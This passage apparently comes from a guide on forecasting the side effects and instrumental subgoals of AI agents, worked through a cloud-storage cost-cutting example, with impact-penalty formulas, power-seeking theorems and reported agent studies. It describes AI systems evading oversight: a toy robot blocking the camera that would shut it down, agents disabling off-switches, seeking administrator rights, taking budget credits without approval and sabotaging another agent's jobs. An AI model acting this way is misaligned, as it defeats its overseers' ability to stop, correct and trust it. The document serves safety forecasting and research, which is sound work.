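where |S| is the number of states and x runs over all of them. Suppose the company has ten snapshots, each of which either exists or doesn't, so there are 1,024 possible states. With γ = 1, deleting one snapshot makes half of the states unreachable and costs 0.5. Deleting all ten leaves one reachable state and costs 0.999. The measure does respond to size, but the first snapshot costs more than the other nine together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, possibly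 learned from human feedback.

With γ = 1, the agent receives no penalty for turning off replication, because it can turn replication back on. This omission is serious if a disk fails while replication is off.

*Attainable utility preservation* asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals, called auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected score on auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing:

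penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong goal and want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

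The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost everything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes.

The *future-task* method pays the agent a bonus for leaving the world usable:

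bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that someone will want task i next. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to complete that task from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. On this account, side effects matter because people will want to use the same surroundings for something else. On its own, the bonus would also reward taking the sushi from the customer, since some future tasks involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far, and replace N with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The agent then gets no extra credit for keeping a task possible when inaction would have made it impossible. They prove that, in environments without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere and gives the same incentives as relative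 reachability.

### The penalty for losing the backups

This example uses restoring last month's files as the only auxiliary goal in the storage case. The probabilities below are invented and serve as the Q-values, with no discount for time.

| Change to the account | Chance of restoring the files | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0 |
| Turn off replication | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Delete the snapshots | 0.60 | 0.39 |
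| Do both | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The penalty for doing both is more than twice the sum of the separate penalties, 0.43, because each safeguard compensates when the other is missing. Scoring each measure alone and adding the results would therefore badly underestimate the penalty for the worst pair.

The scale here is 0.99, so the scaled penalty for removing both safeguards is about 0.90. If reaching $7,000 is worth 1 and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, removing them has an adjusted reward of about 0.40. Shutting down idle machines and moving old data has a reward of 1, assuming that neither affects the restore, so an agent with this penalty would do that instead. But if the company had no idle machines and no rarely used data, the only alternative would be doing nothing, which has a reward of 0. The agent would then remove both safeguards unless λ were above about 1.1.

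The ranking also depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Suppose turning off replication lowers the chance of staying online after a failure at the main site from 0.98 to 0.20. Suppose also that moving old data to slower storage lowers the chance of opening an old file within a minute from 0.99 to 0.05. If each measure has no other effects, the unscaled penalties are:

| Measure | Restore files | Restore files and stay online | All three goals |
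|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off replication | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Delete the snapshots | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Move rarely used data | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Shut down idle machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the snapshots is the worst single measure in the first column, turning off replication is the worst in the second, and moving data is the worst in the third, even though the account is the same in all three.

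This seems to conflict with a result in *Conservative Agency*. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect on one of their boards. They take this as evidence that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others. That is plausible on a small board, where almost every goal requires moving around freely, but in a cloud account, restoring files and opening them quickly depend on different things. A forecaster should therefore choose auxiliary goals based on what the company actually uses the account for.

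### The box in the corner

The side-effects board from *AI Safety Gridworlds* became the standard test for these measures. The shortest route on this board pushes a box into a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on it for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high visible reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. This was expected, because neither algorithm had a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

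Unreachability doesn't solve the problem. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines when penalized for unreachability, but took the safe route under all three with relative reachability or attainable utility. These results somewhat overstate how well the successful measures would work in practice, because the researchers chose β separately for each board by looking at the hidden score, which a company wouldn't have.

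Turner and colleagues tested five boards, including one with an off-switch and one with a vase on a belt. Their full method passed all five. Relative reachability in its original form passed the box board but disabled the off-switch and put the vase back on the belt. The researchers expected it to pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the failures probably come from its original baseline and from counting only losses, not from reachability itself.

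In the future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues removed the dependence on the hidden score by using the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. An agent rewarded only for reversibility pushed the box into the corner in every run, while one with an exactly computed future-task bonus never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent averaged 0.22 side effects per run. On a larger board with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent using the network averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

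That is much smaller than a cloud account with millions of files. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out another limit, which is that measures of this kind assume the agent's description of the world includes whatever the agent might damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores, such as those from smaller language models, so that a penalty of this form can be used with language-model agents.

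### The authorization boundary

Tests of current agents often define side effects by permission instead of impact. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set the user authorized, the side effects are W \ A, the changes in W that are not in A. *Task Success Is Not Enough* applies this definition to the whole trace of a run, so turning replication off without permission counts even if the agent later turns it back on. It records the change, the object and the violated rule for each breach, which is usually enough to tell whether the agent picked the wrong file, did more than the request covered, acted before clearing up an ambiguity or used a tool without permission.

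This needs no simulation of what would have happened otherwise, but somebody has to write A. The agent's administrator rights don't settle what belongs in A, because they determine what the agent is able to do, and the company may have permitted much less. The 30% request includes nothing about replication, so the forecaster has to decide beforehand whether the company's policies imply permission to turn replication off.

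The boundary also doesn't measure how large a side effect is. Moving one file without permission counts as one breach, and so does deleting every backup in a single command. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) partly fills this gap by labelling unauthorized actions with their direct harm, such as a privacy breach, a financial loss or a security compromise.

Whether an action is permitted doesn't determine its impact. If the company approves the deletion of old snapshots and one of them holds the only copy of last year's accounts, the loss is a side effect that W \ A leaves out. An agent that emails a customer list to an outsider has crossed the boundary without changing anything in the storage account. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* records unauthorized requests that succeeded separately from lasting changes, because disclosure can do harm without changing any state. A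 forecaster can use the boundary to decide whether a change was permitted and a measure such as attainable utility to judge how much it matters.

### Where the impact measures fail

Arbital describes the hope that "low impact" is a simpler idea than "no bad impact", because it wouldn't require a full account of what people value. The difficulties it lists mostly concern a very capable system that tries to minimize a penalty, but smaller versions of them appear in the storage case.

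*Offsetting* means undoing the effects of one's own work. In Arbital's example, an AI system cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual number of deaths where it was. The storage agent could lower the bill and then run up other charges. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the result. The endpoint above has to hold for a week for the same reason. Some offsetting is useful, such as closing the front door after opening it, and a ban on all offsetting would stop the agent from cleaning up after itself.

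Exempting everything that follows from the completed task doesn't work either. If the task is to paint all cars pink, people noticing that their cars are pink shouldn't count as a side effect. But if the paint were made of self-replicating machines that went on to consume their surroundings, the exemption would cover that too. The difference is obvious to a person, but it is hard to state without relying on the judgments about good and bad that the measure was supposed to avoid.

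In a *chaotic system*, tiny differences grow into large ones, so every action may already have the maximum impact. Any movement of air eventually changes the weather everywhere, and once an agent has incurred the full penalty for that, the penalty no longer discourages it from causing a hurricane on purpose. A storage system can behave similarly if d compares physical disks bit by bit, because saving one small file may change where thousands of later files are stored. Deleting the snapshots would then add little to the total impact. Counting only foreseeable effects is a possible repair, but Arbital objects that this might permit releasing a poison as long as nobody knows whom it will hurt. For the storage case, a coarser measure is enough, such as the chance of restoring last month's files, which hardly depends on where they sit on the disk.

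*Stasis incentives* are reasons to keep the world from changing. An agent penalized for every departure from a baseline may try to hold everything else in place, for example by making its programmers do exactly what they would have done without it. The agent that takes sushi from a customer is a mild case. In the storage account example, the agent might block colleagues from deleting their own files.

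Stuart Armstrong first noticed the *backup agent* problem, which arises when two agents have the same task and each would take over if the other did nothing. Suppose that both storage agents plan to remove both safeguards. The restore probability is 0.10 whether or not a given agent acts, because if it does nothing, the other removes the safeguards. Each agent's penalty is therefore |0.10 − 0.10| = 0, although together they have lowered the probability by 0.89. A forecaster can avoid this by defining the baseline as the account with neither agent running.

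Offsetting and stasis arise when an agent responds to the penalty, so they needn't be a problem for someone who only uses the measure to count effects. Chaos and the backup agent distort the count even then. A flawed measure can still help decide what to ask about. Arbital suggests sorting a plan's effects by size and showing the largest to the operators, who can then judge which ones they want.

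### Measuring afterwards and predicting beforehand

After a run, someone can inspect the logs, list the unauthorized changes and see which safeguards still work. Comparing the account with its starting state requires only a record of that state. Comparing it with what would have happened without the agent is harder, because nobody observed that outcome. For example, if a disk failed on the same day, some of the data loss might have occurred anyway.

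The timing of the check also matters, because the company might not discover the missing snapshots until it next needs one. Runs in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* last at most five minutes and 35 turns, and the paper warns that failures that emerge over days or across sessions may not appear.

Predicting side effects requires everything that measuring them does, plus a forecast of what the agent will do and a model of the consequences. Most of the gridworld experiments gave the agent that model. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency*, for example, had perfect models of their boards. The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it did not account for the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

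In the storage example, with file restoration as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 0.89 if the agent takes the largest saving first, 0 if it takes the most reversible measure first, and about 0.29 on average if it picks a pair of measures at random. With the previous section's probabilities for these methods, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.50. No single run would produce that value, because by the same table the penalty after a run with two measures would be 0, 0.04, 0.39 or 0.89.

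This calculation covers only harms that somebody thought to include. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. The harm was easy to recognize once it had happened, but the problem was discovered only after the product reached Asia.

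## Listing the subgoals the system is likely to adopt

After stating the endpoint, the forecaster lists the subgoals that could lead the agent to it. He works backwards through everything that has to be true first, then adds subgoals that would help with almost any task and subgoals that the agent's surroundings make easy. The list should include more subgoals than the agent will actually pursue, because an unnecessary entry takes only a few minutes to check, while a missing one leaves its side effects out of the forecast.

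### Working backwards from the bill

The agent has to carry out at least two of the four measures to bring the bill down to $7,000. For each measure, the forecaster asks what has to be true before the agent can do it. He then asks the same about each answer, and stops when he reaches something already true of the account.

Suppose only administrators in this company can delete snapshots or turn off replication, and the agent starts with an ordinary user account. Getting administrator rights is then a subgoal, even though the request doesn't mention it.

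| Measure | What the agent needs first | What else this would let it do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old snapshots | The date of each snapshot, administrator rights | Delete current snapshots, change other people's access, switch off alerts |
| Turn off replication | Administrator rights | The same |
| Move rarely used data | Records of who opened which files | See what colleagues have been reading |
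| Shut down idle machines | Usage figures, permission to stop machines | Stop machines that people are using |

Five of the six pairs include snapshots or replication and therefore require administrator rights, while any single measure appears in only three. This makes it easier to predict that the agent will seek the rights than to predict which measures it will choose. The earlier invented probabilities were 50% that the agent chooses the largest saving first, 30% that it chooses the most reversible measure first, and 20% that it chooses a random pair. With these, the chance that it seeks administrator rights is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5/6, or about 67%, compared with 60% for deleting the snapshots.

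If the company has already given the agent administrator rights, the agent doesn't need to seek them, but the forecaster should still list what they permit. They let the agent switch off an alert or delete the wrong snapshot.

Working backwards can also reveal measures that aren't in the table. The endpoint concerns the charge on one account, which the agent could also reduce by moving some of the storage to another department's account. This would bring the charge down to $7,000 without saving the company any money.

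### How a planner arrives at a subgoal nobody listed

Some subgoals matter only because something might stop the agent, and these are easy to miss when working backwards by hand. In *AGI safety course workbook*, a set of Google DeepMind teaching slides, Shah and Krakovna describe deliberate planning as a short program that goes through every possible plan, predicts and scores the consequences, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The program contains no list of subgoals, so any subgoal it pursues comes from its search through plans.

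Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* describes a robot that moves around a small grid with six boxes and a hole in the corner. Its designers want it to push one box into the hole. They give it a reward of 1 if a box is in the hole once the task is over and the robot is off, and they subtract a tiny amount for each step. But the environment is noisy, so one box in the hole gives the robot only a 99% chance of the reward. Two boxes give it a 99.99% chance, and a third raises that slightly. The designers also installed a camera that points along the bottom row into the hole and turns the robot off as soon as it detects a box there.

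A robot that knows nothing about the camera pushes in one box, and the camera turns it off. A robot that can predict the camera's reaction first pushes a box in front of the camera, then pushes the other five into the hole unseen, and finally pushes in the box that was blocking the view. The reward has no term for the camera, but blocking it becomes a subgoal because the camera would otherwise end the run after one box.

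Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem: animated version*, and varied how far ahead the robot could plan. At a planning depth of 6, the robot pushes one box into the hole and the camera turns the robot off, as the designers intended. At depth 17, it starts blocking the camera and gets two boxes in. At depth 20, it blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes. Someone who had watched the robot only at depth 6 would have had no reason to list "block the camera" as a likely subgoal. Armstrong also points out that a robot with no model of the camera can learn to block it by trial and error, so the forecaster can't rule out the subgoal just because the agent doesn't plan.

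To find such subgoals, the forecaster can write down everything that could stop or restrict the agent, and ask of each item whether the agent would do better without it. Suppose a script withdraws the storage agent's access once the bill falls to $7,000. If the company wants the bill "as low as possible", the script prevents further savings, so disabling it belongs on the list of likely subgoals. If the company wants a 30% cut, the script takes effect only when the agent has finished, so the agent gains little by disabling it.

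Armstrong's programmed robot finds the best action in every situation on a very small board. A language-model agent considers far fewer plans, and its training may have removed multi-step strategies like the robot's. The robot's behavior is therefore a good source of subgoals to list, but a poor guide to how likely a language-model agent is to adopt them.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

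The forecaster can list the convergent subgoals mentioned earlier before reading the request. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist, keeps the goal, and has more resources and greater abilities. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom called it the instrumental convergence thesis.

Shah and Krakovna give their students six such subgoals:

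- staying in operation
- preventing anyone from changing the system's goal
- gaining resources and power
- becoming more capable
- tricking people into thinking that the system is helping them
- overcoming people's ability to stop it

In the storage case, staying in operation might mean renewing a login that is about to expire, and gaining resources might mean starting extra machines to scan the files faster.

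*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of part of this argument. In the simplest case, an agent can go left, where there is one possible outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. We don't know how much the agent values each outcome, so we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always takes the best outcome has a 75% chance of going right.

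The theorem doesn't require independent values. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, of which 6 put the highest value on the left and 18 put it on the right. The original proof guaranteed only that the best outcome is on the right in at least half of the orders. Whenever the left outcome is best, swapping its value with that of one particular outcome on the right makes the right better, so each order that favors the left has its own matching order that favors the right. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee to three-quarters for a small environment with one outcome on one side and three on the other.

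For the general version, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates, let F(s) be the set of futures that the agent can reach from state s. Its power in s is roughly the average, over the goals it might have, of the best score it can achieve from there. The theorem is then:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then Power(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

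γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ means that if we rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, s gives more power than s′ at least as often as the reverse. Shutdown typically leaves an agent with a single future, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it.

"Most" here counts every rearrangement equally, but nobody chooses a storage agent's goal that way. The company wants a bill of $7,000, and an agent that has reached it gains nothing from having many other futures available. The result also concerns optimal policies. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says he makes no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

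Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the tendency to adopt instrumental subgoals is weaker than Bostrom claims, because something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources first.

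In the example with four outcomes, suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If going right carries no penalty, it is the better choice 75% of the time. A penalty of 0.25 lowers that to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%.

Gallow also draws the agent's desires at random, and finds that rational agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. The tendencies he does find are weak. When there are n options, they make a favoured choice more likely than 1 in n, but its probability can still be well below half.

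Philosophers also dispute other parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with one of Gallow's three tendencies. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate. Forecasters also need to decide what counts as promoting a goal, because if anything that makes success even slightly more likely counts, almost everything in the cloud account belongs on the list.

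A practical solution is to use the six general subgoals as a checklist and compare the effort each would take with how much it would help the agent in this particular task. Renewing a login takes seconds, and the agent may be unable to finish without it, so this subgoal should get a high probability. Copying itself to an outside server should get a very low one, because it would take effort and wouldn't help with the bill.

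### Limits that come with a subgoal

An agent pursuing one subgoal usually has others to protect, which limits the damage it will do. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't mind if the oven melts. But while getting cocoa powder for the cake, he'll take care without being told not to ruin the oven or smash the eggs, because he still needs them.

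Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a chef who bakes the same cake because he wants his restaurant to succeed. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might need. He also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them, and he leaves them some clean plates, whereas a chef who cared only about the cake might take every one. Wentworth and Lorell think this behaviour resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI system that doesn't resist people's efforts to oversee and correct it.

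In the storage case, their argument correctly rules out some subgoals. The agent won't delete the billing records, because it has to read the bill, and it won't shut down the machine it is running on. But it doesn't need the old snapshots for any later step, just as the chef doesn't need the oven once the cake is done. If the agent cares only about the bill, the argument therefore doesn't show that it will keep the snapshots. If it instead treats the bill as one part of the company's success, as the chef treats the cake, it has a reason to keep them.

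Wentworth and Lorell recognize this limit, saying that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city who has nothing to do with the restaurant. To solve this, they propose an agent with no terminal goal, which avoids obstructing any subgoal that is useful for a wide range of goals, no matter whose. Such an agent would probably protect the backups, because many people's work depends on being able to recover files. It might not protect an archive that only one accountant uses. The proposal is a research direction, and they don't claim that anyone has built such an agent.

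The forecaster can still use the argument to decide which entries deserve attention. For each thing a subgoal might damage, he asks whether the agent needs it for a later step. The answer changes during the run. The agent has a reason to preserve its temporary files until it has applied the last measure, but no reason of its own to clean them up afterward, so "leave things behind" also belongs on the list.

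### What the environment makes easy

Two agents with the same task and the same permissions may adopt different subgoals because one encounters an option that the other does not. Kanchi (2026) tested this in *Permitted but Unauthorized* with pairs of agents that shared a system for building and releasing software. Each agent was responsible for one release, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other's jobs, which would set the other agent back.

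Kanchi varied whether the agent's options listed an action against the other release, whether they stated that action's payoff, and whether the agents' scores depended on beating each other. The agents always had the tool for interfering. The table gives the number of runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed (each of four conditions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
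| Listed, no competition, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent interfered unless the action was on its list, even when interfering would have helped it. Zero cases in 52 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and GLM-5's zeros are weaker evidence because it returned empty text in 28–35% of its calls in two of the conditions where the action wasn't listed. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 runs of a set-up where earlier models interfered about nine times in ten. A listed action is therefore a reason to predict a subgoal, but how likely the agent is to adopt it depends on the model.

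For the storage task, the forecaster should read everything the agent will see, including tool descriptions and the cloud provider's recommendations for saving money. If one recommendation is "turn off replication and save $2,500 a month", the agent will see both the option and how much it saves.

Deleting every subgoal that isn't on such a menu would be a mistake. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave agents tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention but that the agents could find in their tools and files. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the agent could either scale the service down and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval.

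The study covered seven tasks in eight versions each. Ten models attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these and three tasks accounted for 73, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The reported percentages imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from those two versions, so at most 68 were violations.

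A shortcut belongs nearer the top of the list when the official procedure is blocked, or when the rules permit the shortcut and it helps with the task. In the standard version, where the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. They took it in 37 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 17 runs if it helped with the task and about 1 if it didn't. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

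In the storage case, the forecaster should therefore ask what the agent would do if each permitted measure failed. If there are no idle machines, for example, the agent can save only $1,500 by moving the rarely used data. To reach $7,000, it would have to remove a safeguard or find something new, such as another department's account. The study's tasks were short and had no irreversible consequences outside the test, so its rates may not apply to a live account.

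Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested a wider range of influences in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. They varied 12 features of these scenarios independently, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of bad behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

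Four features had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what people wanted, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. A forecaster can check for all four by reading the agent's instructions. If they include "Use your own judgement and don't bother the team", the forecaster has reason to rate every unauthorized subgoal as more likely.

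In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where agents almost never took a useless shortcut. But the shortcut there either helped with the assigned task or didn't, while Järviniemi and colleagues say their cues about effectiveness tended to be subtle, and they don't know whether the models noticed them. *Instrumental Choices* is the closer match for a cost-cutting agent that can see the dollar saving next to each measure.

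The effect sizes in *Propensity Inference* also call for caution, because the researchers at first saw almost no bad behaviour and had to modify the scenarios to produce more. Some of the behaviour they counted was also fairly innocent. In one scenario, recent Claude models failed to send an email that a user had requested, often because they asked him a question first.

Putting the three steps together gives a working list for the storage agent. These are some of the entries:

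| Subgoal | Why it is on the list | When to rate it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Get administrator rights | Five of the six pairs need them | The agent can grant them to itself |
| Turn off replication | It saves $2,500 a month | A menu shows the saving |
| Renew the login | The agent can't finish without it | The login expires within 24 hours |
| Disable the script that withdraws access | It limits further savings | The request is "as low as possible" |
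| Charge storage to another department | It lowers this bill | Permitted measures fail |
| Leave temporary files behind | No later step needs them gone | The request doesn't mention cleaning up |

### A new version of the model may need a new list

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests whether training a model to pursue goals more effectively steadily adds power-seeking subgoals to the list, as the convergence argument might suggest. It uses OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available model whose developers released copies saved at different points in its training. The last stage of training rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

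Researchers gave the same 76 test prompts, about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, to 16 copies of a model saved at different points in its training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of that kind. The share that did was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, before the later stages of training. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of the last stage, then fell to 11.8% in the final release.

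A forecaster who had tested the copy from step 200 would therefore have given these subgoals far too much weight when predicting what the released model would do. Someone who tested only the first and last copies would have missed the rise. The forecaster should check the list again whenever the company's provider updates the agent's model, even if the task and the account stay the same.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall fall. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers from step 200, and two judges labelling at random would agree on about half. It agreed on 88% of the final answers, but it could have reached the same figure by finding no such reasoning in any of them. The paper's abstract and main text also give different p-values for the fall (0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract, 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text), though all four are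 below the usual 0.05 threshold. The test covers only what the model writes in response to a prompt, and a model that writes about evading shutdown might not try to do so while cutting a storage bill.

### Finding what the list has missed

A trial run on a replica of the account can reveal subgoals missing from the list. The forecaster goes through the log and matches each change to a subgoal on the list. If the agent edits a billing label and no listed subgoal explains the edit, the list is incomplete.

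But a trial in which everything works may not reveal much. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the logs of all 86 shortcut cases. In 83 of them, the agent appeared to have taken the shortcut to get its task done, and in 74 of those 83 it had tried the official procedure first. The forecaster should therefore repeat the trial with obstacles, such as no idle machines or a data transfer that fails halfway, and see what the agent tries next.

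Before any trial, two people can list the likely subgoals separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one person lists 12 subgoals, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both, so together they have found 14. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one is still missing. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to overlook the same subgoals. For example, two engineers who start from the same table of four measures may both forget that the agent could move the charges to another department.

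## What past behaviour reveals about how the system chooses

Given a list of likely subgoals, we still need to predict which of them the agent will pick. The most obvious evidence is what it did in earlier runs. Suppose the company has logs of 200 runs in which the agent cut the storage bill and never removed both safeguards. In all 200, a lock prevented the agent from turning off replication. The company now plans to remove the lock and wants to know what it can infer from the 200 runs about the next one.

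### Treating the agent as a causal model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an observer can predict an agent from its past behaviour alone. They represent the agent by a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and some hidden factors. The equations determine what the agent expects to follow from each decision and from an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable to a fixed value regardless of its usual causes. The agent need only behave as if it contained these equations.

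The first assumption is that the agent is competent, so it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. Utility, Y, is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can see. The second assumption is that the agent is *grounded* in the setting where people observed it, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there. This is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in that setting. The observer needs results for every decision, so the agent must have tried each one at least occasionally.

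Many models can make the same predictions in the old setting but different ones in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision is worse than some alternative under every model that fits the data. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety, since the company mainly wants to rule out losing both safeguards.

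### Two models that fit the same patients

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 or 0 depending on the patient's blood pressure. Patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The observer sees only the blood pressure, the treatment and the result. The company that runs the system now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone.

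The table gives the result of treatment 0, then treatment 1, for each type. Models A and B are two possible models inside the AI.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual results | Z set to 1, model A | Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

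Both models reproduce the usual results exactly, so no amount of data from the old setting can distinguish between them. But the AI would give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug if it had model A, and treatment 0 if it had model B.

The *preference gap* is how much better one treatment is than another in the AI's model. Among the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 worked for all and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. Nobody has seen the other 60% with Z at 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would work for all of them, so the gap could be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The same reasoning for treatment 0 gives −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't exclude either treatment, but the data has still narrowed the possible gaps, because without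 it both numbers would be −1.

### When the observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this calculation to cases where the agent also sees some context c, such as the patient's age. If an intervention sets a variable to z, the lowest expected score that decision d could have in the agent's model is

low(d) = E[Y | c, z] · P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

and the highest that another decision d* could have is

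high(d*) = (E[Y | c, z] · P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z))

The probabilities in the first formula come from cases where the agent took d, and those in the second from cases where it took d*. The observer can rule out d* if and only if there is some d for which low(d) is greater than high(d*).

If there is no context and the decision doesn't affect how often z occurs, this simplifies to

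P(z) · A > 1 − P(z)

where A is the lead of d over d* in the cases where z occurred. The left side is the advantage that people have observed, and the right side is the share of cases they haven't observed under z. For treatment 1, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6.

Prediction therefore improves quickly as the new condition becomes more common in the old data. The lead has to exceed 67 percentage points if z occurred in 60% of cases, 25 points if it occurred in 80%, and about 5 points if it occurred in 95%. If z occurred in half the cases or fewer, no lead is large enough.

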